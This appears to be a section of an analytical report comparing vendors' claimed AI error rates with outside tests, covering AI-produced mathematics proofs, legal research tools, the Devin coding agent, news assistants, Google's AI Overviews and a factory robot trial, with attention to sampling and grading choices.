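OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven preprints, but they were not a random sample. If they had been, the 95% lower limit for the share of manuscripts with a nontrivial mistake would be about 76%. These preprints all claimed progress on central problems, and such papers may have longer and riskier arguments than the rest. Liu also presents the finding in a table of "selected results" that compares the team's tools with ordinary models, so it is a demonstration chosen by people who want to show that OSVerify works. If the team also ran the tool on preprints in which it found nothing, the rate for the whole group would be lower.

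The finding is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's review. The company had strong reason to check its most prominent results carefully, yet it missed a real mistake in eleven of them. This makes it more likely that the manuscripts nobody has examined closely also contain mistakes.

The pass rate also depends on the grading standard. All eleven manuscripts would fail if any nontrivial mistake counted as failure, and all would pass if the main conclusion only had to be true or repairable. The looser standard may suit a mathematician who wants to use the theorem, and the stricter one a student who wants to learn from the proof.

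### What a random audit would add

An auditor could number the roughly 420 manuscripts without complete Lean proofs and draw 60 at random, with no more than one from any family so that a shared mistake doesn't count twice. Specialists would then read each of the 60 in full. If they found that three of the main arguments failed, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

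The interval is wide, but it would apply to all 420 unformalized manuscripts, including those that nobody has opened. It implies that about 21 of them contain failed arguments, with a range of 4 to 58. OpenAI's list of three withdrawals can't support such an estimate, because a manuscript gets onto the list only if someone happens to read it closely.

The audit would also show how well public scrutiny had worked. If OpenAI's list of corrections already included one of the three failed arguments, readers had perhaps found a third of the errors, though three cases are too few for much confidence. The specialists could record repairable mistakes separately, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether such mistakes count as failures.

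Even this audit would estimate only the displayed error rate. To estimate how often the model's finished proofs are wrong, the auditor would have to sample from all 4,000 attempts, and only OpenAI has those.

### Conjectures drawn at random

Outsiders can avoid the vendor's selection by choosing the problems themselves. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models on conjectures drawn at random from new mathematics papers. Customers could use these models, but not the October model.

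The sampling frame came from OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures that software extracts from recent preprints and updates weekly. The snapshot for 21 June 2026 held 3,738 conjectures, most of them from papers uploaded since early February. A small model, GPT-5 Mini, classified 3,030 as still open and posed as open questions by the papers' authors. The researchers then removed 769 from papers whose main subject wasn't mathematics or wasn't listed. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, rechecked the rest and rejected another 337, which left 1,924, mostly in combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry.

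Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture at random from each. This kept a few papers with many conjectures from dominating the sample. The results therefore estimate an average over papers, not over conjectures.

The test had three passes, each with a stronger or more expensive model. In every pass the model could return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved". The model was told that a claimed solution with a gap was far worse than an honest "unresolved". Only unresolved conjectures went on to the next pass, along with the earlier attempts.

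| Pass and model | Conjectures | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 118 |
| 2. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 92 |
| 3. GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 75 |

The share of conjectures with a proposed solution fell from 41% in the first pass to 18% in the third. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the model used in the third pass, received only the conjectures that the other models had failed to solve, so its lower share doesn't mean that it was the weakest. It could also use their earlier attempts, and 7 of its 11 proofs built on them.

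Altogether, the models proposed solutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 62.5% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 69%). The median cost per conjecture was $0.97 in the first pass, $0.41 in the second and $1.71 in the third.

### How many of the solutions were right

A fresh copy of the model that had produced each solution then reviewed it. The reviewers accepted 105 of the 125 solutions (84%) and rejected the other 20. So of the 200 conjectures, 105 received a solution that passed review, 20 received one that failed and 75 received none. OpenAI hasn't published this breakdown for its 4,000 problems.

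If the reviewers were always right, 20 of the 125 proposed solutions were wrong, an error rate of 16%, or 10% of all conjectures. But the reviewers probably missed some mistakes, because a copy of the same model can make the same errors. If they caught only 60% of the wrong solutions and never rejected a right one, 33 were wrong. All 17 solutions from the third pass passed review, which could mean that GPT-6 Astra Pro was more accurate or that it missed its own mistakes.

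Liu gives reasons for caution about AI reviewers. In one test, a fairly weak open model had to judge solutions to research problems while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. On its own, it could meet that limit only by accepting everything. With OSVerify's two-agent method, the same model caught 58% of the invalid solutions. Stronger models can miss errors too. Twelve rounds of checks with leading models found nothing wrong in a draft proof of a long-standing conjecture in number theory. OSVerify then found a mistake that affected three places in the argument.

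Jenne and colleagues looked through the reviews for obvious problems but didn't have experts verify the solutions. They warn against reading their figures as the rate at which models solve open problems.

Experts could improve the estimate without reading all 125 solutions, by checking the 20 rejected ones and a random 40 of the 105 accepted ones. Suppose they agreed with 18 of the rejections and found mistakes in 8 of the 40 accepted solutions, or 20%. The estimated number of wrong solutions would be 18 + (0.2 × 105) = 39, an error rate of 31%.

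### When a correct answer misses the point

Some counterexamples were so simple that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures can hardly have overlooked them. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians had probably assumed, without writing it down, that their conjectures didn't cover such trivial cases.

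A counterexample that a conjecture's authors implicitly excluded has the same problem as a formal statement in Lean that doesn't match the original. The model can reason flawlessly and still give an answer that is useless to the person who posed the question. Jenne and colleagues asked a model whether the authors might have implicitly excluded each counterexample, and it rated this as plausible for a significant share of those from the first two passes.

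They also had a model rate the novelty of the counterexamples that passed review. About 60% of those from the first two passes were objects a specialist would routinely try, and the rest came from standard modifications of such objects. In the third pass, five of the six required a less obvious choice. The same kind of model produced both the answers and the ratings, so the ratings are only a rough guide.

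In nine cases, a later preprint had settled the conjecture before the model answered. The first pass allowed web searches, and the typical response made 18. Three of the nine proofs still gave an independent argument. Others followed almost immediately from known results. A count of "open problems solved" would include all of these proofs unless someone checked the literature.

Random drawing exposed these problems but didn't cause them. A company choosing results to publish has good reason to leave out a counterexample consisting of one point. This may help explain why, by Leech and colleagues' count, 56% of the proposed solutions in the random sample were counterexamples, compared with 21% of the results in OpenAI's release. The conjectures themselves could also explain the difference. Mathematicians have usually already tried the easy counterexamples to a famous conjecture, while a conjecture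 in a paper from March may never have been seriously tested.

The 62.5% from the random sample shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's 9%, mainly because of that difference in difficulty. The customer's model and the internal one worked on different populations of problems, and their solutions were judged by different standards, so the higher rate doesn't show that the customer's model performed better.

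The study tested only OpenAI's models. It also ran each pass only once, so it can't show whether a second run would have solved the same conjectures. In the second and third passes, the models received a summary of the relevant definitions instead of the whole paper, and according to the reviews, these summaries were often incomplete. A test with better summaries might produce fewer trivial counterexamples.

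### Problems that mathematicians chose

The First Proof test has much better grading but far fewer problems. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research problems that they had already solved but whose proofs they hadn't published, so the models couldn't look up the answers and the graders knew that a proof existed.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to Liu, about five looked correct after expert review. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, had six solutions accepted by a majority of assessors. A difference of about one problem is too small to show which system was better.

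For a second round later in 2026, the organisers tested four systems themselves and had experts referee the solutions. Jenne and colleagues report that at least seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This measures what the best of the four systems could do on each problem, which is capability in the sense used earlier. If exactly seven problems had a passing solution, the average success rate across the 40 attempts could range from 17.5%, if one system passed on each of the seven, to 70%, if all four did.

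Besides judging correctness, the experts noticed that in three problems a model's argument differed from the known solution, which suggests that it hadn't simply found the mathematicians' own proof. Several solutions used other people's work with so little credit that the organisers would have called it plagiarism in a human submission.

Mathematicians chose these problems, so the company couldn't pick ones that suited its model. But the problems weren't a random sample, so a confidence interval for "research mathematics" based on ten such problems would have no clear meaning. Each problem also had to have an existing proof, which excluded false conjectures and problems that nobody could yet solve. A conjecture in Jenne and colleagues' sample could have a proof, have a counterexample or be beyond current mathematics, like any new question a mathematician takes up.

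Google DeepMind's early 2026 study of problems posed by Paul Erdős covered a much larger set. According to Liu, Aletheia attempted 700 problems and autonomously solved four open ones, a rate of 0.6%. DeepMind also reported what happened to every candidate answer, so readers could distinguish the problems the system answered wrongly from those it didn't answer. Systems have improved greatly since then, so the 0.6% rate is a poor guide to current models, but OpenAI could publish the same breakdown for its 4,000 problems.

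A list of open problems also needs checking, because some of them may already have been solved. Liu describes an Erdős problem that GPT-5.2 Pro appeared to have solved in January 2026, until people noticed that the problem had been on a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

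## Legal, coding, search and robot products: vendor claims and outside tests

Lawyers, programmers and factory managers can't verify an AI product's work with a proof checker, so outside tests usually rely on people to judge the outputs, often on questions those people chose. None of the tests below used a random sample of real use, so each measures an error rate only for its testers' own list of questions or tasks.

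### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. An executive at its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, said the company's method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Both companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the results.

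Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to these two tools and to a third, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They copied 20 questions from an existing benchmark and 20 from a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered the list publicly before running it, so they couldn't quietly drop questions that the tools answered well. (They had already tried one of the questions, and they reworded some during the test to get an answer with factual content.)

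Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth person, using only the written instructions, regraded 48 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time (kappa = 0.77). An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

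| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it answered so few questions fully. Without the incomplete answers, its hallucination rate is 46%, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

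Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to be wrong. If false statements were equally common per word in both tools, about 26% of Lexis+ AI's answers would contain one if they were as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half the difference between the tools' error rates.

Many of the mistakes would be hard for a busy lawyer to spot. Magesh and colleagues list ten Westlaw examples, four of which state roughly the opposite of what the court decided. Another states that Nebraska's highest court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

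How far these results contradict the advertising depends on what the vendors meant. When asked about the notable opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge. The link was genuine, so the answer arguably met the promise of hallucination-free links while misleading the reader. After the test, LexisNexis released a second version and said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". There is some doubt about even that narrower promise, because Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases supposedly decided in 2025.

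Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results came out. Its executives had also used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false.

The choice of questions probably raised the hallucination rates, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses that a database search wouldn't fix, such as confusion over overturned cases. But the 22 questions that contained a false premise don't explain the high rates, since the tools were most accurate on those and still hallucinated often on general research questions. The questions may have been easier than real work in one way, because graders need known answers and lawyers often research points that no court has settled.

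By a simple count, all three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered the same questions without a database. That result would support a vendor that claimed only to reduce hallucinations. But when the researchers counted only questions that got a direct answer, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

The tests took place between March and May 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the legal tools on sale in late 2026. It is still unclear, however, what a "hallucination-free" claim covers.

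### Devin

Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer in March 2024. One of its videos showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, by installing and running another developer's project. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the software issues in the SWE-bench benchmark, about three times as many as earlier systems.

The video and the benchmark figure are compatible. An agent that succeeds 13.86% of the time has a 53% chance of at least one success in five independent tasks, and a 95% chance in twenty. Viewers who took the video as typical would have badly overestimated Devin, but Cognition itself had published a figure that implied that it failed on 86% of issues.

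In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that their team at the AI lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks from the team's own work. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the team judged the other 3 inconclusive. This 15% success rate is close to Cognition's benchmark figure. The match must be partly luck, because 3 successes in 20 would be consistent with any rate from about 5% to 36% even if the tasks had been a random sample. Still, the test gave no reason to think Cognition had inflated its benchmark result.

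Devin succeeded at the first two tasks it tried, but at only one of the next 18. In the first two, it moved data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and built a tool for checking claims about the positions of Jupiter and Saturn. If the team had published after those two tasks, readers would have seen a perfect record.

The results also varied by type of work.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
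|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All three successes came from the 11 tasks that didn't involve the team's existing code. This could be chance, since three randomly placed successes would all land in those 11 about 14% of the time. But if the difference is real, a company that mostly maintains old software would have a success rate below the overall 15%. Husain and colleagues found no pattern that let them predict which tasks would work.

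The people who set the tasks also graded them, and they knew whose work they were grading. They graded some tasks leniently. They counted research notes for a chatbot as a success because the notes were useful as a plan, although some of the code was wrong. They marked another task as inconclusive because it turned out to be impossible, but Devin had spent more than a day on it and invented features that didn't exist, which a stricter grader would have called a failure. The failure rate is between 70% and 85%, depending on how the inconclusive tasks are counted.

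The choice of tasks may have raised the failure rate. Several involved the team's own tools, such as the programming system nbdev, which probably appeared less often in Devin's training data than mainstream software. But the team wanted these jobs done, so they are better evidence about real use than puzzles would be.

An engineer at Liquid AI reported similar results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Of ten tasks on the company's chat application, Devin fully completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another. The trial cost $212. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer compared using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer and had begun paying for it privately. The engineer still complained that such tools failed when a task became slightly more complex.

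The product may have improved in those four months, and the engineer had probably also learned which tasks to give it. A high failure rate can also be tolerable if failures take little time. If a success saves an hour and checking each attempt takes five minutes, an agent that fails 80% of the time still saves an average of seven minutes per task. Failures took much longer at Answer.AI, where one team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before writing it in about 90 minutes.

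There is less evidence from 2026 on how Devin performs in ordinary work. In *I Gave Devin 10 Real Tasks. It Completed 3*, West (2026) chose ten backlog tasks that a junior developer might handle, and Devin completed three. Even if the tasks had been a random sample, which they weren't, that result would be consistent with a success rate between 11% and 60%. West also presents the result as proof that Devin fell short of the hype, and people whose trials went as expected have less reason to write about them. Across the three trials, Devin fully completed 7 of 40 tasks, but the trials cover different versions of Devin, and the pooled rate would be too low if disappointing results are more likely to be published.

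Coding agents have improved greatly since 2024, so none of this evidence can be used to estimate how reliable the leading ones are now. Benchmarks such as SWE Atlas, described earlier, give better evidence about recent agents, though researchers chose those tasks too. A software team can better estimate an agent's error rate on the team's own work by picking 50 closed tickets at random and giving the agent the code as it stood before each fix.

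### News questions put to AI assistants

The errors Bing and SearchGPT made at launch showed that AI search tools could misreport a source, but not how often. The largest outside test for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages, and their journalists graded the answers.

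beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* repeats the main result that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, according to Library Learning Space. These two figures add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both kinds of problem.

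Readers who only want to know whether the facts are right should therefore use the 20% figure, and those who want to follow the links should also look at the 31%. The 45% also combines very different products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure would mislead someone using one of them.

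The questions weren't a random sample of what people ask. News changes quickly, so an assistant that relies on old information will do worse on it than on stable facts, and the error rates are probably higher than for assistants' answers in general. It is harder to tell whether they are too high for the news questions the public asks. Broadcasters may have chosen stories that were complicated or important in their own countries, while the public may ask vaguer questions, which could be easier or harder to answer well.

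The graders had a stake in the result. The EBU and BBC argue that publishers need more control over how assistants use their content, and the broadcasters are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Their journalists were well qualified to judge whether an answer misrepresented a broadcaster's story, but they might have been stricter than readers about a missing credit. Having independent graders mark a random subset, without knowing which assistant wrote each answer, would have shown how much this affected the results.

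This was the second round, following a BBC study published in February 2025. The BBC compared its own results from the two rounds and found some improvement, but error levels were still high. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeated rounds would be more useful than a single figure if each reused some questions and added new ones, because otherwise a change in the error rate could come from a change in the news.

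### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, carry a warning that they may include mistakes. To find out how often they do, the New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to run 4,326 searches using SimpleQA's short factual questions. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for AI Overviews, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

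Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. An answer was "ungrounded" if the linked sites didn't completely support it, according to beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, which reproduces part of the newspaper's article. The ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 37% to 56%.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |
| Correct, but not fully supported by the links | 31% | 51% |
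| Correct and supported | 54% | 40% |

The last two rows are calculated by multiplying the published percentages. AI Overviews made about two-fifths fewer mistakes in February than in October (first row), but the share of answers that a careful reader could confirm from the links fell from 54% to 40%. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it cited a source that didn't support it, and by a standard like theirs AI Overviews got worse. Oumi stresses that standard in its own account and describes half of AI Overviews as untrustworthy.

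With 4,326 questions, chance alone would move the 9% by less than a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether SimpleQA resembles what people type into Google. Each question has one short, already recorded answer, which a search engine should be good at finding. People also ask for advice, comparisons and explanations, where an answer can go wrong in more ways, so the test may understate the error rate for ordinary searches. It may also overstate it, because many real searches are much easier than a benchmark designed to challenge language models.

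Google said the study had "serious holes", and Particle.news' *Study Says Google’s AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* reports that the company pointed to problems in the benchmark. The objection is reasonable when errors are rare. If 3% of the benchmark's recorded answers were wrong and AI Overviews answered those questions correctly, Oumi would have marked those correct answers as mistakes, and the true error rate would be 6% instead of 9%. The objection is weaker against the finding about links, which doesn't depend on the benchmark's answers in the same way.

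Digital Today's *Google AI Overviews wrong 1 in 10 answers*, citing Ars Technica, adds that Google may use different models for different searches. The 9% error rate would then be an average across the models Google used for these questions, and harder or more popular kinds of search might get a different mix.

A vendor's own test can produce a less favorable figure than an outside test. Particle.news cites a report that an internal Google test found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time, three times the rate that Oumi measured for AI Overviews. The two figures don't conflict if Google tested the model without search results, since GPT-5.2 also made more errors with search switched off.

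News outlets multiplied the 9% by the number of Google searches. At five trillion searches a year, that gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour, which matches the "tens of millions" in Particle.news, while The Decoder and Digital Today reported millions. Oumi's test can't establish that every search produces an AI Overview, which the higher figure requires, or that ordinary searches go wrong as often as SimpleQA questions do, which all of these estimates require.

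### A robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind. The most widely reported result came from two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where an Apptronik humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

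凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not give the number of trials, task duration or line speed. The number of trials greatly affects how precisely the failure rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 1% to 20%, compared with about 3% to 5% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000. Both calculations assume that the trials were independent and that DeepMind reported all of them.

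What the 96% measures is just as important. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and failures are independent. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, it fills only 66% of containers without a mistake. If it fills 96% of containers without a mistake, it places about 99.6% of brackets correctly. Even then, a person has to correct some failures, and one reader quoted in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) remarked that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line. At one attempt a minute, a 4% failure rate means a failure every 25 minutes on average.

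DeepMind's own laboratory results suggest that the choice of task also favoured the robot. 智东西 reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports even more varied results for the previous model. The same robot with the same hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. A company that filmed only the unscrewing would have shown a nearly reliable robot, even if it had included every failed attempt.

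DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its weak results as well as its strong ones. The results came from more than 200 tasks, on which DeepMind says success rates rose by 30% to 100% over its earlier model. These must be averages for types of task, because some individual gains were much larger, such as the toolbox figure, which rose from zero. The earlier model also scored zero at sweeping in this comparison, but Humanoid.guide lists a 32% success rate for Gemini Robotics 2 on a dustpan task. The two tests must have differed in the robot, the task or the baseline model.

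DeepMind and its partners chose the bracket task, ran it and reported the result. They probably picked a job for the first trial that they expected to go well, but an outsider can't quantify how well the robot would do elsewhere in the same plant.

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) has published a more careful way to test robots. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) used blind, randomized trials and statistical analysis to compare models that had learned many tasks with models that had learned only one. A person usually has to set out the objects before each attempt. If that person knows which model is about to run, they may place a cup slightly closer to the robot for the one they hope will win. When the order is random and hidden, such differences affect both models about equally. Random order also helps if the lighting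 changes or a gripper wears out during the day.

TRI found that learning many tasks first made the models more successful and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. But TRI was testing its own models, so this wasn't an outside check of a vendor. Random assignment also didn't make the tasks a random sample of what robots do in factories or homes. The method can indicate which of two models is better at the chosen tasks in a controlled setting. For the bracket job, the same approach could compare the robot with a human worker, whose error rate neither Gasgoo nor 凤凰网科技 gives.

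### The gaps side by side

Each gap in the table is the error rate outsiders measured minus the rate the vendor showed or claimed. A negative gap means the vendor's error rate was higher.

| Product | Vendor's demonstration or claim | Outside result | Gap | Likely effect of the outsiders' choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Links free of hallucinations | 17% of answers hallucinated | 17 points, if the claim covers whole answers | Probably raised the error rate |
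| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Hallucinations "nearly zero" | 33% of answers hallucinated | About 33 points | Probably raised it |
| Devin (video) | One job, completed | 85% of 20 tasks not completed | 85 points | May have raised it |
| Devin (benchmark) | 86% of issues unresolved | 85% of 20 tasks not completed | −1 point | May have raised it |
| News assistants | No comparable figure | 45% of answers with a significant problem | Unknown | Unclear |
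| AI Overviews | 28% wrong, reportedly, for Gemini 3 | 9% of answers wrong | −19 points | Unclear |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 4% of attempts failed | No comparable figure | Unknown | Not applicable |

The average gap depends too much on which claims we include to serve as a discount for the next product launch. The five known gaps average 23 points, but without the Devin video the average drops to 7.5. If we take LexisNexis to have promised only genuine links, the first gap may also nearly disappear.

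Each gap also combines two differences. The first is between the vendor's figure and the deployed error rate, which is what a discount should correct. The second is between the deployed rate and the outsiders' result, and it comes from their choice of items and their grading. The tests measure only the sum. If Westlaw's tool was wrong on 20% of lawyers' real questions, then 13 of the 33 points came from the test. If it was wrong on 40%, the gap is too small a discount. Grading alone can produce differences this large, since the strict and lenient instructions for the medical notes described earlier gave rates 69 points apart.

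The rows also count different things, including answers with an unsupported citation, software tasks that a team gave up on, and short factual questions, so their average would have no unit. It wouldn't represent AI products in general either, because testers tend to pick products with bold claims or many users, and they chose these claims because they seemed worth checking. OpenAI's mathematics results don't fit the table because nobody outside the company knows how many wrong proofs it discarded.

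Even a well-measured average discount would be unfair to vendors that had already been candid. Cognition's video and its benchmark figure both described Devin in the same month, but the video needed a huge correction and the benchmark figure needed almost none. Adding the 23-point discount to the benchmark failure rate would imply that Devin failed on 109% of issues.
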